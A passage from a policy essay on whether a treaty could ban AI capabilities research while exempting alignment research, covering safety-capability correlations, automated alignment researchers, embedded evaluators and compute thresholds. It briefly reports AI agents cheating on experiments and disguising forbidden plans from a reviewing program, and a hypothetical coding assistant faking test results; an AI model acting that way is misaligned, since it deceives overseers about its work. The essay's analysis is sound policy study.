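Christiano and his critic disagreed less than it first appeared. Christiano thought that human-level AI would arrive perhaps one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released, while the critic put the effect at 8 to 16 weeks. Both were informal guesses about a product launch, and a regulator would have had to estimate the effect of the research method years earlier. Christiano also thought the better argument against his side was that safety-minded researchers had helped to train language models at all. A purpose-based clause would do little to prevent that, because officials would find these researchers' stated purposes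 the easiest to believe.

Scher and colleagues would be more suspicious of training with human feedback today. It is a form of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant, and their commentary counts advances in post-training among the improvements that a research ban would have to cover.

### Do safety scores simply follow capability?

Officials would struggle to permit progress on alignment while forbidding progress on capabilities if models with better alignment scores were usually more capable too. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely safety and capabilities scores are correlated. They combined 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into a single capabilities score for each model, which captured about 71 per cent of the variation between the models. They then ranked the models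 by this score and by each of a range of safety tests, and calculated the correlation between the capabilities ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 100 per cent would mean the rankings were identical, and minus 100 per cent would mean they were reversed.

| What the safety test measures | Test | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
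| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) | HarmBench | −31.4% |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests closely followed capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model, report a better safety score and call it safety progress. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". They also describe more ordinary pressures, such as the need to win grants, that lead researchers to present capabilities work as safety work. A legal exemption for alignment research would add to those pressures.

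The results pose a problem for a clause that permits research by name. Scores on tests of "alignment", in the common sense of giving people answers they like, were among those that correlated closely with capability. Ren and colleagues also list plausible verbal arguments for and against each research area, and find that these arguments predicted the measured correlations poorly. The correlation can also depend heavily on how researchers score a property. Two ways of scoring whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy had correlations with accuracy of 95.5 and 20.1 per cent.

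But a correlation across models does not show that alignment research makes models more capable. Bigger models know more facts, so they repeat fewer misconceptions, but a method for reducing misconceptions wouldn't necessarily make a model better at mathematics. To find out whether it does, researchers have to apply the method to one model and test its capabilities before and after. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model constant can isolate a safety improvement, but they reply that researchers tend to abandon such rules once a test becomes popular, because using a more capable model is an easier way to raise the score. A regulator, unlike a scientific community, could make the rule compulsory.

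The negative correlations are more encouraging for a drafter. Flattery got worse as models improved, so a project that reduces it is less likely to be capabilities research under another name. Ren and colleagues did not cover interpretability, which had no well-established tests.

Later work suggests the correlations are less stable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety tests for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools) on up to 22 models. In one test, a model judges whether records of other agents' behaviour are unsafe. Its correlation with a standard knowledge test was 0.71 when they scored models on both safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when they counted only how often models recognised safe records. For the first nine models they tried, this second correlation had been 0.85. They also found that more knowledgeable models tended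 to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44.

These samples are small, but other reviews have similar findings. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 tests and reports preliminary evidence from several of them that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) concludes that capability and safety in agents are only partly correlated, and that safety training reduced vulnerability by much more than general improvements would predict. Safety research seems separable from capability research for some faults, but nobody can assume this for a new fault without measuring it.

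### Automated alignment researchers

An experiment that kept the models fixed provides direct evidence. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to correct, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods and trying them on small models. Each attempt could use one chip for about 30 minutes. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a separate program rejected any method that clearly damaged the small model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

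The best methods reduced all ten faults, and the improvement carried over to a test that the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also did better than ideas from 28 human researchers on all seven faults that the humans had tried to address. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the agents. The humans had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after a test, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

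Alignment improved without a large loss of capability, which is the important result for the question of separation. However, Chen and colleagues failed a method only if it made the small model clearly less capable, so a method that made the model more capable would pass. Checking only for losses is sensible for a developer, but a regulator would also need to check for gains.

The project would easily pass the types-and-scale test. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for a similar chip, all 1,601 training runs come to about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a third of the amount at which their draft treaty would require approval. This total excludes the computing used to run the agents and, before that, to train the frontier model they depended on.

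The test would also pass a very similar project with the opposite aim. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a small model, one chip and ten hours to raise the model's score in subjects such as mathematics, programming and science. The best agent reached 23.2 per cent on average, up from 7.5 for the untrained models, while the companies' own trained versions scored 51.1. In a later trial on one of the same small models, reported in *TrainExplorer* (2026), an agent using Opus 4.8 reached 30.8, against 44.8 for the company's version. The same AI model can do both kinds of research with much the same equipment. The main difference is which score the agents have to raise, and changing that takes very little work.

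Improvements to the agents may also serve both aims. Chen and colleagues found that their agents did worse without a shared forum for results, although they ran each version only once. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes systems for capabilities work that use a shared pool of data and a common memory of earlier attempts. An effect-based rule would permit a method for reducing flattery but would have to treat a better team of automated researchers as a possible capability gain.

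Even the choice of score does not always reveal the purpose. Chen and colleagues count following instructions as a capability, while Ren and colleagues call it a common measure of alignment. Rank and colleagues told their agents to raise scores on tests including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions created partly for research on how people can supervise an AI that knows more than they do. Under the illustrative clause, a laboratory could truthfully describe a higher GPQA score as progress in either capability or alignment.

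Automated researchers can also misdescribe their own work. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most involved testing the same method again, hoping for a luckier score, but in eight cases the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewing program. One reasoned that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern". None of these eight attempts ranked among the top three methods for its fault. The reviewing programs could read the code as well as the description, but officials reviewing a grant application usually can't.

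The results cover only faults that existing tests can measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that much alignment research involves vaguer tasks, on which AIs doing the research could make systematic errors that neither they nor humans notice. Developers might then be confident in an unsafe system. A purpose-based clause would permit such research because its purpose is sincere, even if its conclusions are wrong.

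### The missing hostile purpose

The main objection to a purpose-based clause is that the weapons conventions prohibit something few governments openly defend. AI has no equivalent of the Geneva Protocol, which gave the conventions their prohibited purpose. Companies make AI more capable to cure diseases, write software and earn money, and most of their customers approve. A clause that prohibited only hostile purposes would fail to cover nearly everything its supporters worry about.

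The danger may not depend on purpose either. Nerve agent in a tank is unlikely to harm a city unless somebody decides to use it. Scher and colleagues fear that a superintelligence could escape human control regardless of what its makers intended, much as an altered H5N1 virus could escape from a laboratory whose researchers meant well. Purpose still affects the risk somewhat, since a developer who worries about safety will probably take more care. But a treaty can require precautions directly, whatever the developer's purpose.

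A defender of the purpose test can reply that the banned purpose need not be hostile. The treaty could ban any research done in order to make general-purpose AI more capable, however good the reason. A company that hopes to cure cancer with a smarter model would then have a prohibited purpose. The word "seeks" in the 2026 American policy on dangerous biology works in much the same way.

This reply works for ordinary capabilities research, where the purpose is usually obvious because companies advertise it, but it works less well when a project has both aims. Suppose a company's programming assistant fakes its test results. The company trains it to stop, partly because faking is dishonest and partly because customers want programs that work. The new version is more honest and finishes more tasks.

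The result depends on how the ban treats mixed purposes. If it covers only projects whose sole aim is capability, the company can continue, but so can anyone who adds a safety aim to a capabilities project. If it covers every project with any capability aim, the company has to stop, and so does much of the alignment research that companies pay for because it improves their products. If it covers projects whose main aim is capability, officials have to rank the motives of a whole company, whose engineers and sales staff may disagree about what the main aim is.

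The whaling court's approach is better than any of these. Officials could ask whether the safety aim would justify the project, at the same size, if the capability gain were worth nothing. The training against faked tests would pass if the company used no more data or computing than it needed to fix the fault. The efficient training method from the earlier example would fail. But the 2017 work on human feedback would also pass, and so might a well-planned frontier model. In both cases officials would correctly identify a sincere purpose and still permit research that made AI more capable.

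### A combined clause

A drafter could therefore keep the permitted purposes and add a limit on the expected effect. This second clause is also an illustration.

> 1. Each party shall prohibit research on general-purpose AI unless:
>    - it has a protective purpose that would by itself justify the project;
>    - its types and scale are consistent with that purpose; and
>    - reviewers do not expect its results to increase the capability of general-purpose AI, or reduce the cost of training it to a given level, by more than a fixed limit.
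> 2. The parties shall count all permitted research each year towards a common ceiling.
> 3. Researchers whose results unexpectedly exceed the limit shall stop, report the results to the authorities and withhold publication until the authorities decide.

The common ceiling works like the one-tonne national limit on Schedule 1 chemicals, and is there because many small gains add up. If all permitted research together could cut the computing needed for a given ability by no more than 10 per cent a year, that amount would take six to seven years to halve, compared with less than eight months at the historical rate that Scher and colleagues cite.

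For research that changes existing models, reviewers could reverse the capability check by Chen and colleagues, rejecting methods that make a model clearly better at general tasks rather than clearly worse. They could run the check on small models before allowing larger tests. However, it would miss gains too small to measure in one project, and its tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following would not detect an improvement in, say, planning a week's work.

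The combined clause produces sensible results for most of the six projects. It permits interpretability work and the misbehaving small model. It prohibits the frontier-scale model, even if the company's plan is excellent, and a training method that saves a lot of computing. Whether it permits work on human feedback depends on how much reviewers expect that work to increase the model's capabilities. The automated researchers may be used to look for cures, but reviewers would have to consider whether improvements to the agents would also speed up capabilities research.

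Some of its errors would allow too much. The 2017 research on human feedback would still pass, because its large effects came years later and partly through investment, and no test of a model can measure such effects. A project can also make AI more dangerous without making it more capable. Researchers trying to strengthen a model's refusals may learn how to remove them, and a model that no longer refuses to help with a weapon may score the same in mathematics as it did before.

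Others would prohibit work that the drafter wanted to protect. A method that made models much more honest might also make them much better at science, since a model that reports its errors can correct them. Reviewers would have to stop the work because it improved scientific ability, no matter how valuable the gain in honesty was.

The clause would also prevent alignment researchers from studying models more powerful than today's. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had a slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, correct an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the corrected version scored 65 per cent on a test of the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The experiment was a small trial of whether one generation of AI can help align the next. To repeat it with a stronger generation, somebody would first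 have to train that generation, which the combined clause forbids.

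## Verifying the purpose of AI research

Inspectors enforcing the combined clause would have to find out how much computing a laboratory uses, what it does with that computing, and why. They could get good evidence of the amount and fairly good evidence of the activity, but much less evidence of the purpose.

### Signs of scale, activity and purpose

| What an inspector could examine | What it is a sign of | How strong it is |
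|---|---|---|
| Number of chips, electricity use and heat | Scale | Strong at declared sites, weak for a few hidden chips |
| Speed of the connections between chips | Activity | Fairly strong for telling training from everyday use |
| Declared workloads that inspectors rerun | Activity | Strong for what the chips calculated |
| Experiment records | Activity and purpose | Fairly strong if complete and written at the time |
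| Research plans | Purpose | Weak alone, better when compared with the records |
| Staff interviews | Purpose | Moderate, since staff may be loyal or afraid |
| Whistleblowers | Purpose | Strong if they bring documents, but nobody can rely on one appearing |
| What the laboratory does with its results | Purpose | Strong, but late |

Scale is the easiest to check because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and large numbers of them use a lot of electricity. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues provides for inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic at every declared cluster. Some of these measurements also help to identify what the chips are being used for. With the methods of 2025, training a model required much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables at a site that was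 meant only to answer users' questions.

Operators might also have to declare each workload so that inspectors could rerun a sample of it and compare the results. Suppose a laboratory divides its log of a training run into 10,000 segments and falsifies 1 per cent of them. If inspectors rerun 300 segments chosen at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false segment. But this check would not detect a laboratory that describes its calculations truthfully and lies only about their purpose, because every segment would match.

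To learn a project's purpose, inspectors could start with a research plan that the laboratory filed before the work began, as the judges did in the whaling case. Suppose the stated aim was to reduce a model's flattery. Inspectors could then check the experiment records to see which versions of the model the team kept. Keeping the versions that flattered least would support the stated aim, but if the team kept the versions that were best at programming, the laboratory would need to explain why. Inspectors couldn't rely only on which tests the team ran, because a careful safety team also tests programming to check that its method hasn't damaged the model.

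How a laboratory uses its results can reveal even more about its purpose. For example, it might discover a training method that improves both honesty and speed, put it into a commercial product within a week and never run the remaining honesty experiments. That would be good evidence of the laboratory's priorities, but by then the method would already be in use.

### Interviews, employment records and auditors

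Article IX of the draft treaty deals with checking the research ban. It requires each country to have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explains to them what is restricted and penalises violations. It also lists three methods that the treaty's Research Controls division could use:

- interviews with people who used to do restricted research or who work close to it;
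- monitoring of these people's employment;
- auditors embedded in high-risk organisations, including former AI laboratories and projects that are difficult to distinguish from restricted research.

Alignment laboratories would be obvious candidates for an embedded auditor.

American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews and supply the auditors. Article IX of the version published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives both jobs to the treaty's agency and adds the researchers' "whereabouts" to what officials may monitor. An international staff might seem more neutral to other countries, but the United States and China would probably trust their own people more.

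Employment monitoring has a precedent in the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. Tracking where AI researchers work could give inspectors leads. If twenty people who once trained large models joined a company with no known product, inspectors should visit it, since employment contracts alone would not show what they were working on.

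Interviews are practical only if the number of researchers is manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000. They counted 2,708 contributors named in publications about six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, then raised the figure to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which do not publish enough detail. The estimate is rough, but it would be useful for planning even if it were wrong by half. If two officials spent half a day with each researcher once a year, the interviews would take 5,000 person-days a year, which is full-time work for about 23 interviewers.

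Scher and colleagues think that only hundreds of people are critical to the most advanced AI research. They cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with an enormous computing budget. However, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge.

Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large secret project, with many researchers and chips. But they acknowledge that a search for a different kind of AI "might only involve a few researchers and commonly available hardware". They call verifying research controls a complex task that would need continual revision.

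### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

AI companies have begun to try something like embedded auditors without a treaty. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early trials involving METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly obtain data about the infrastructure.

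On 12 September Dario Amodei promised to give independent evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, soon promised employee-like access too. At the end of the month, executives of six companies signed a White House document that included a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

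Within a week, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. It also acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

By 15 October the company had gone further, giving six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may challenge these in public without revealing what they cover. Another evaluator, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, has less access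 and needs approval to publish.

METR's staff still aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. The last restriction would be a serious problem for anyone enforcing a ban on capabilities research. An inspector who couldn't see a model's basic design could miss a new architecture like the transformer, which is the kind of advance the ban was meant to stop. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other firms, though it generally tries to share architectural details when the stakes justify it.

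OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company chose four organisations:

- Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error.
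- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the insides of models to help monitor and debug training.

Goodfire's work would be hard to classify under a research ban, because debugging a training run may remove a dangerous fault but may also make the model more capable.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors may get access to source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the engineers responsible, depending on their task. Assessors with that access could learn a good deal about a project's purpose. But thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that they have no access to the company's internal chat and can speak only to certain people. Apollo's team of six has four months. It may publish what employees say only if OpenAI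 formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

This rule would especially limit an inspector's ability to judge purpose. An inspector can often confirm from a log that an engineer ran an experiment, but the engineer's own account may be the only evidence of why they ran it.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that, according to safety researchers, the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, said he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. According to thezvi, the stated reason for the dismissals was that the researchers had inappropriately shared information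 during outside work on safety. Even if the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

None of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether a project described as alignment research is in fact alignment research. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators could one day check compliance with commitments to slow AI development. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims, a method that might also be adapted. For example, a company could claim that it had not used a training method from its alignment team in any commercial model, and an evaluator with access to the code could look for the method there.

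### Knowledge leaves no stock

Chemical inspectors can weigh a stock, seal it and watch it being destroyed. AI research produces knowledge, and a better training method may fit on a few pages. Copying those pages leaves the original in place, so an inspector will never find a shortage like the missing 150 g of sarin in the earlier example. Deleting every file would not destroy the method either, because the people who developed it would remember how it works.

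Article IX provides for secure channels for researchers to report accidental discoveries so that officials can contain them. Scher and colleagues suggest American procedures for handling nuclear secrets as a possible model. But these channels depend on the discoverer's honesty, since nobody else knows about the discovery.

A method leaves evidence when someone uses it. Training runs between the draft's two thresholds may use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar method in such a run would suggest that someone had done restricted research. Similarly, the use of chlorine cylinders in Syria revealed what an inspection of the stock could not. However, nobody would check the methods used in training runs below the lower threshold.

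The records may not reveal a company's purpose when the same experiment can serve two. Suppose one company trains its programming assistant to stop faking test results because it wants the model to be honest, and another does so only to please customers. Both could use the same code and data and keep the same version of the model. Applying the test from the whaling case would then produce the same result for both companies, and both would have a more capable product.

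### When AI agents do the research

In automated research, the person who sets the purpose does not do the work. A manager writes an instruction, and AI agents choose the methods, run the experiments and report the results. One advantage for inspectors is that the instruction is in writing and a computer can store every version of it, along with everything the agents did, whereas human researchers settle many things in conversation.

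AI agents doing research may produce something other than what they were told to look for. Agents told to reduce flattery might find a change that also halves the cost of training, even though nobody asked for that. The Hugging Face break-in is a real example, since it began as an internal test. Agents may also misdescribe what they are doing, as a few did in the experiments by Chen and colleagues.

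An inspector would therefore have to compare the instruction with both the agents' records and the result, and the records can be enormous. METR and Redwood had to leave much of the analysis at OpenAI to AI agents, which were often unreliable. An inspector who did the same would have to trust one set of agents to report accurately on another. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that results are less certain for groups of agents than for single models.

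Scher and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous research. Inspectors enforcing a limit on training runs would not have detected either of the 2026 experiments in which agents improved small models on a single chip, so they would also need to know what people ask their models to do. AI companies already monitor some requests, for instance to catch attempts to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how complete that monitoring is.

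### A quantity test that weakens every year

The amount of computing is the strongest evidence available to inspectors, but it becomes less informative as training methods improve. The draft treaty's upper limit on training, 10²⁴ FLOP, is a hundred times the 10²² below which nobody needs permission. At the historical rate, a threefold fall each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take:

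- 3.3 × 10²³ after one year;
- 1.1 × 10²³ after two;
- 3.7 × 10²² after three;
- 1.2 × 10²² after four.

Soon afterwards anyone could train it without asking permission. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, the gap lasts log 100 ÷ log *r* years. This is about 4.2 years for a threefold yearly fall, and would be about 2.6 years for a sixfold fall, an illustrative faster rate.

Governments could respond by lowering the thresholds, but they would then have to monitor smaller clusters too. If better methods reduced the amount of computing required, the draft's allowance of 16 unmonitored H100 chips would have to shrink at the same rate to give the same protection.

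| Yearly fall in computing needed | Hundredfold gap used up after | Allowance of 16 chips shrinks to one after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent (the ceiling suggested for the combined clause) | 44 years | 26 years |
| Threefold (historical estimate) | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| Sixfold (illustrative) | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |

Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

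A better training method increases what people can do with chips they already own. Chemical weapons inspectors don't face this problem. It takes as much sarin to kill a person now as it did when the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997, so the treaty's one-tonne limit on the most dangerous agents is as strict now as it was then. Even if chemists invent a stronger poison, the sarin already in storage doesn't become any stronger.

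The research ban is meant to slow this process, and the first row of the table shows how much difference it could make. Even a partly effective ban would help, because progress also depends on how many people and experiments contribute to it. But the quantity limits would then stay effective only as long as the research ban worked, and inspectors would find it much harder to verify that ban than to count chips.

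### Would partial detection be enough?

A ban can work without catching every violator, because a government that wants to cheat has to consider the chance of discovery. Supporters of verification can argue that a large secret project would be risky because few companies supply advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors inside them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow new chips from these suppliers, although China is building its own supply chain and existing chips would be harder to find.

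The draft treaty also makes it easier to inform on a project. Article X protects whistleblowers and their relatives from retaliation, offers them asylum and cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting a violation.

If each member of a secret project independently had a 1 per cent chance per year of reporting it (an illustrative figure), the chance of at least one report within two years would be about 98 per cent for a team of 200, but only about 10 per cent for a team of five. Frontier models have so far needed hundreds of people, which looks encouraging for detecting the kind of project that currently matters most.

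The Soviet biological programme is a reason to treat such figures with caution. Biopreparat had a huge staff, but it was more than 15 years old by the time Vladimir Pasechnik defected. Many of his colleagues may have known little, and those who knew more had good reason to be afraid of talking. An authoritarian government could probably keep an AI project secret in the same way, and would have far fewer people to silence.

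The argument from deterrence is therefore fairly convincing for large projects in open countries, but it is mostly about finding hidden projects. A company that exploits an exemption for alignment research doesn't have to hide its chips or staff. It can declare everything except its real purpose, and many of its employees may sincerely believe the purpose it gives.

### What inspectors would learn

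To get better evidence of purpose, inspectors have to see more of a laboratory's work, much of which is secret for commercial or military reasons. Chemical inspectors can often avoid learning these secrets. For example, they can test a sample to find out whether a tank contains sarin without learning how the factory makes its other products. But an AI inspector who wants to know whether a training method would make models more capable has to understand the method, and could then explain it to a competitor.

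The information that AI companies most want to protect can be the same information that evaluators need to judge a model's risk, according to a source in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. People familiar with the companies' recent negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

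Possible safeguards include having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from serving two companies at once. Charnock and colleagues add background checks, limits on what evaluators may take off site and a waiting period before they can join a competitor. These measures protect secrets, but some also make the evidence worse. Staff are less likely to criticise a project while a manager is in the room, and METR has asked for private interviews.

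The stakes would be higher between governments. Under the draft treaty, Chinese auditors could work inside American laboratories and American auditors inside Chinese ones. If the transformer had been a secret, an auditor who learned it could have saved her country about two years of research at the historical rate of progress. The treaty would forbid her government to use what she had learned, but that would offer little protection if the treaty collapsed. American officials rejected the biological weapons protocol in 2001 partly because they had a similar fear about inspections.

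Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. Their draft treaty allows less physical access at military and intelligence sites and relies more on automated checks there. It also lets a researcher's home government oversee interviews to prevent misconduct. This oversight might protect a researcher from foreign officials who tried to recruit or threaten him, but it would also discourage him from revealing his own government's violations.

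Technology could reduce the conflict for some kinds of evidence. A sealed computer that both governments had examined could rerun part of a training job and report only whether the result matched the declaration, without showing the code to foreign officials. Engineers would still have to make such a device secure, and Scher and colleagues describe research on AI verification as at an early stage. Even a perfect device would confirm only what the chips had calculated. Somebody would still have to read the laboratory's plans and talk to its staff to judge why it wanted the calculation.
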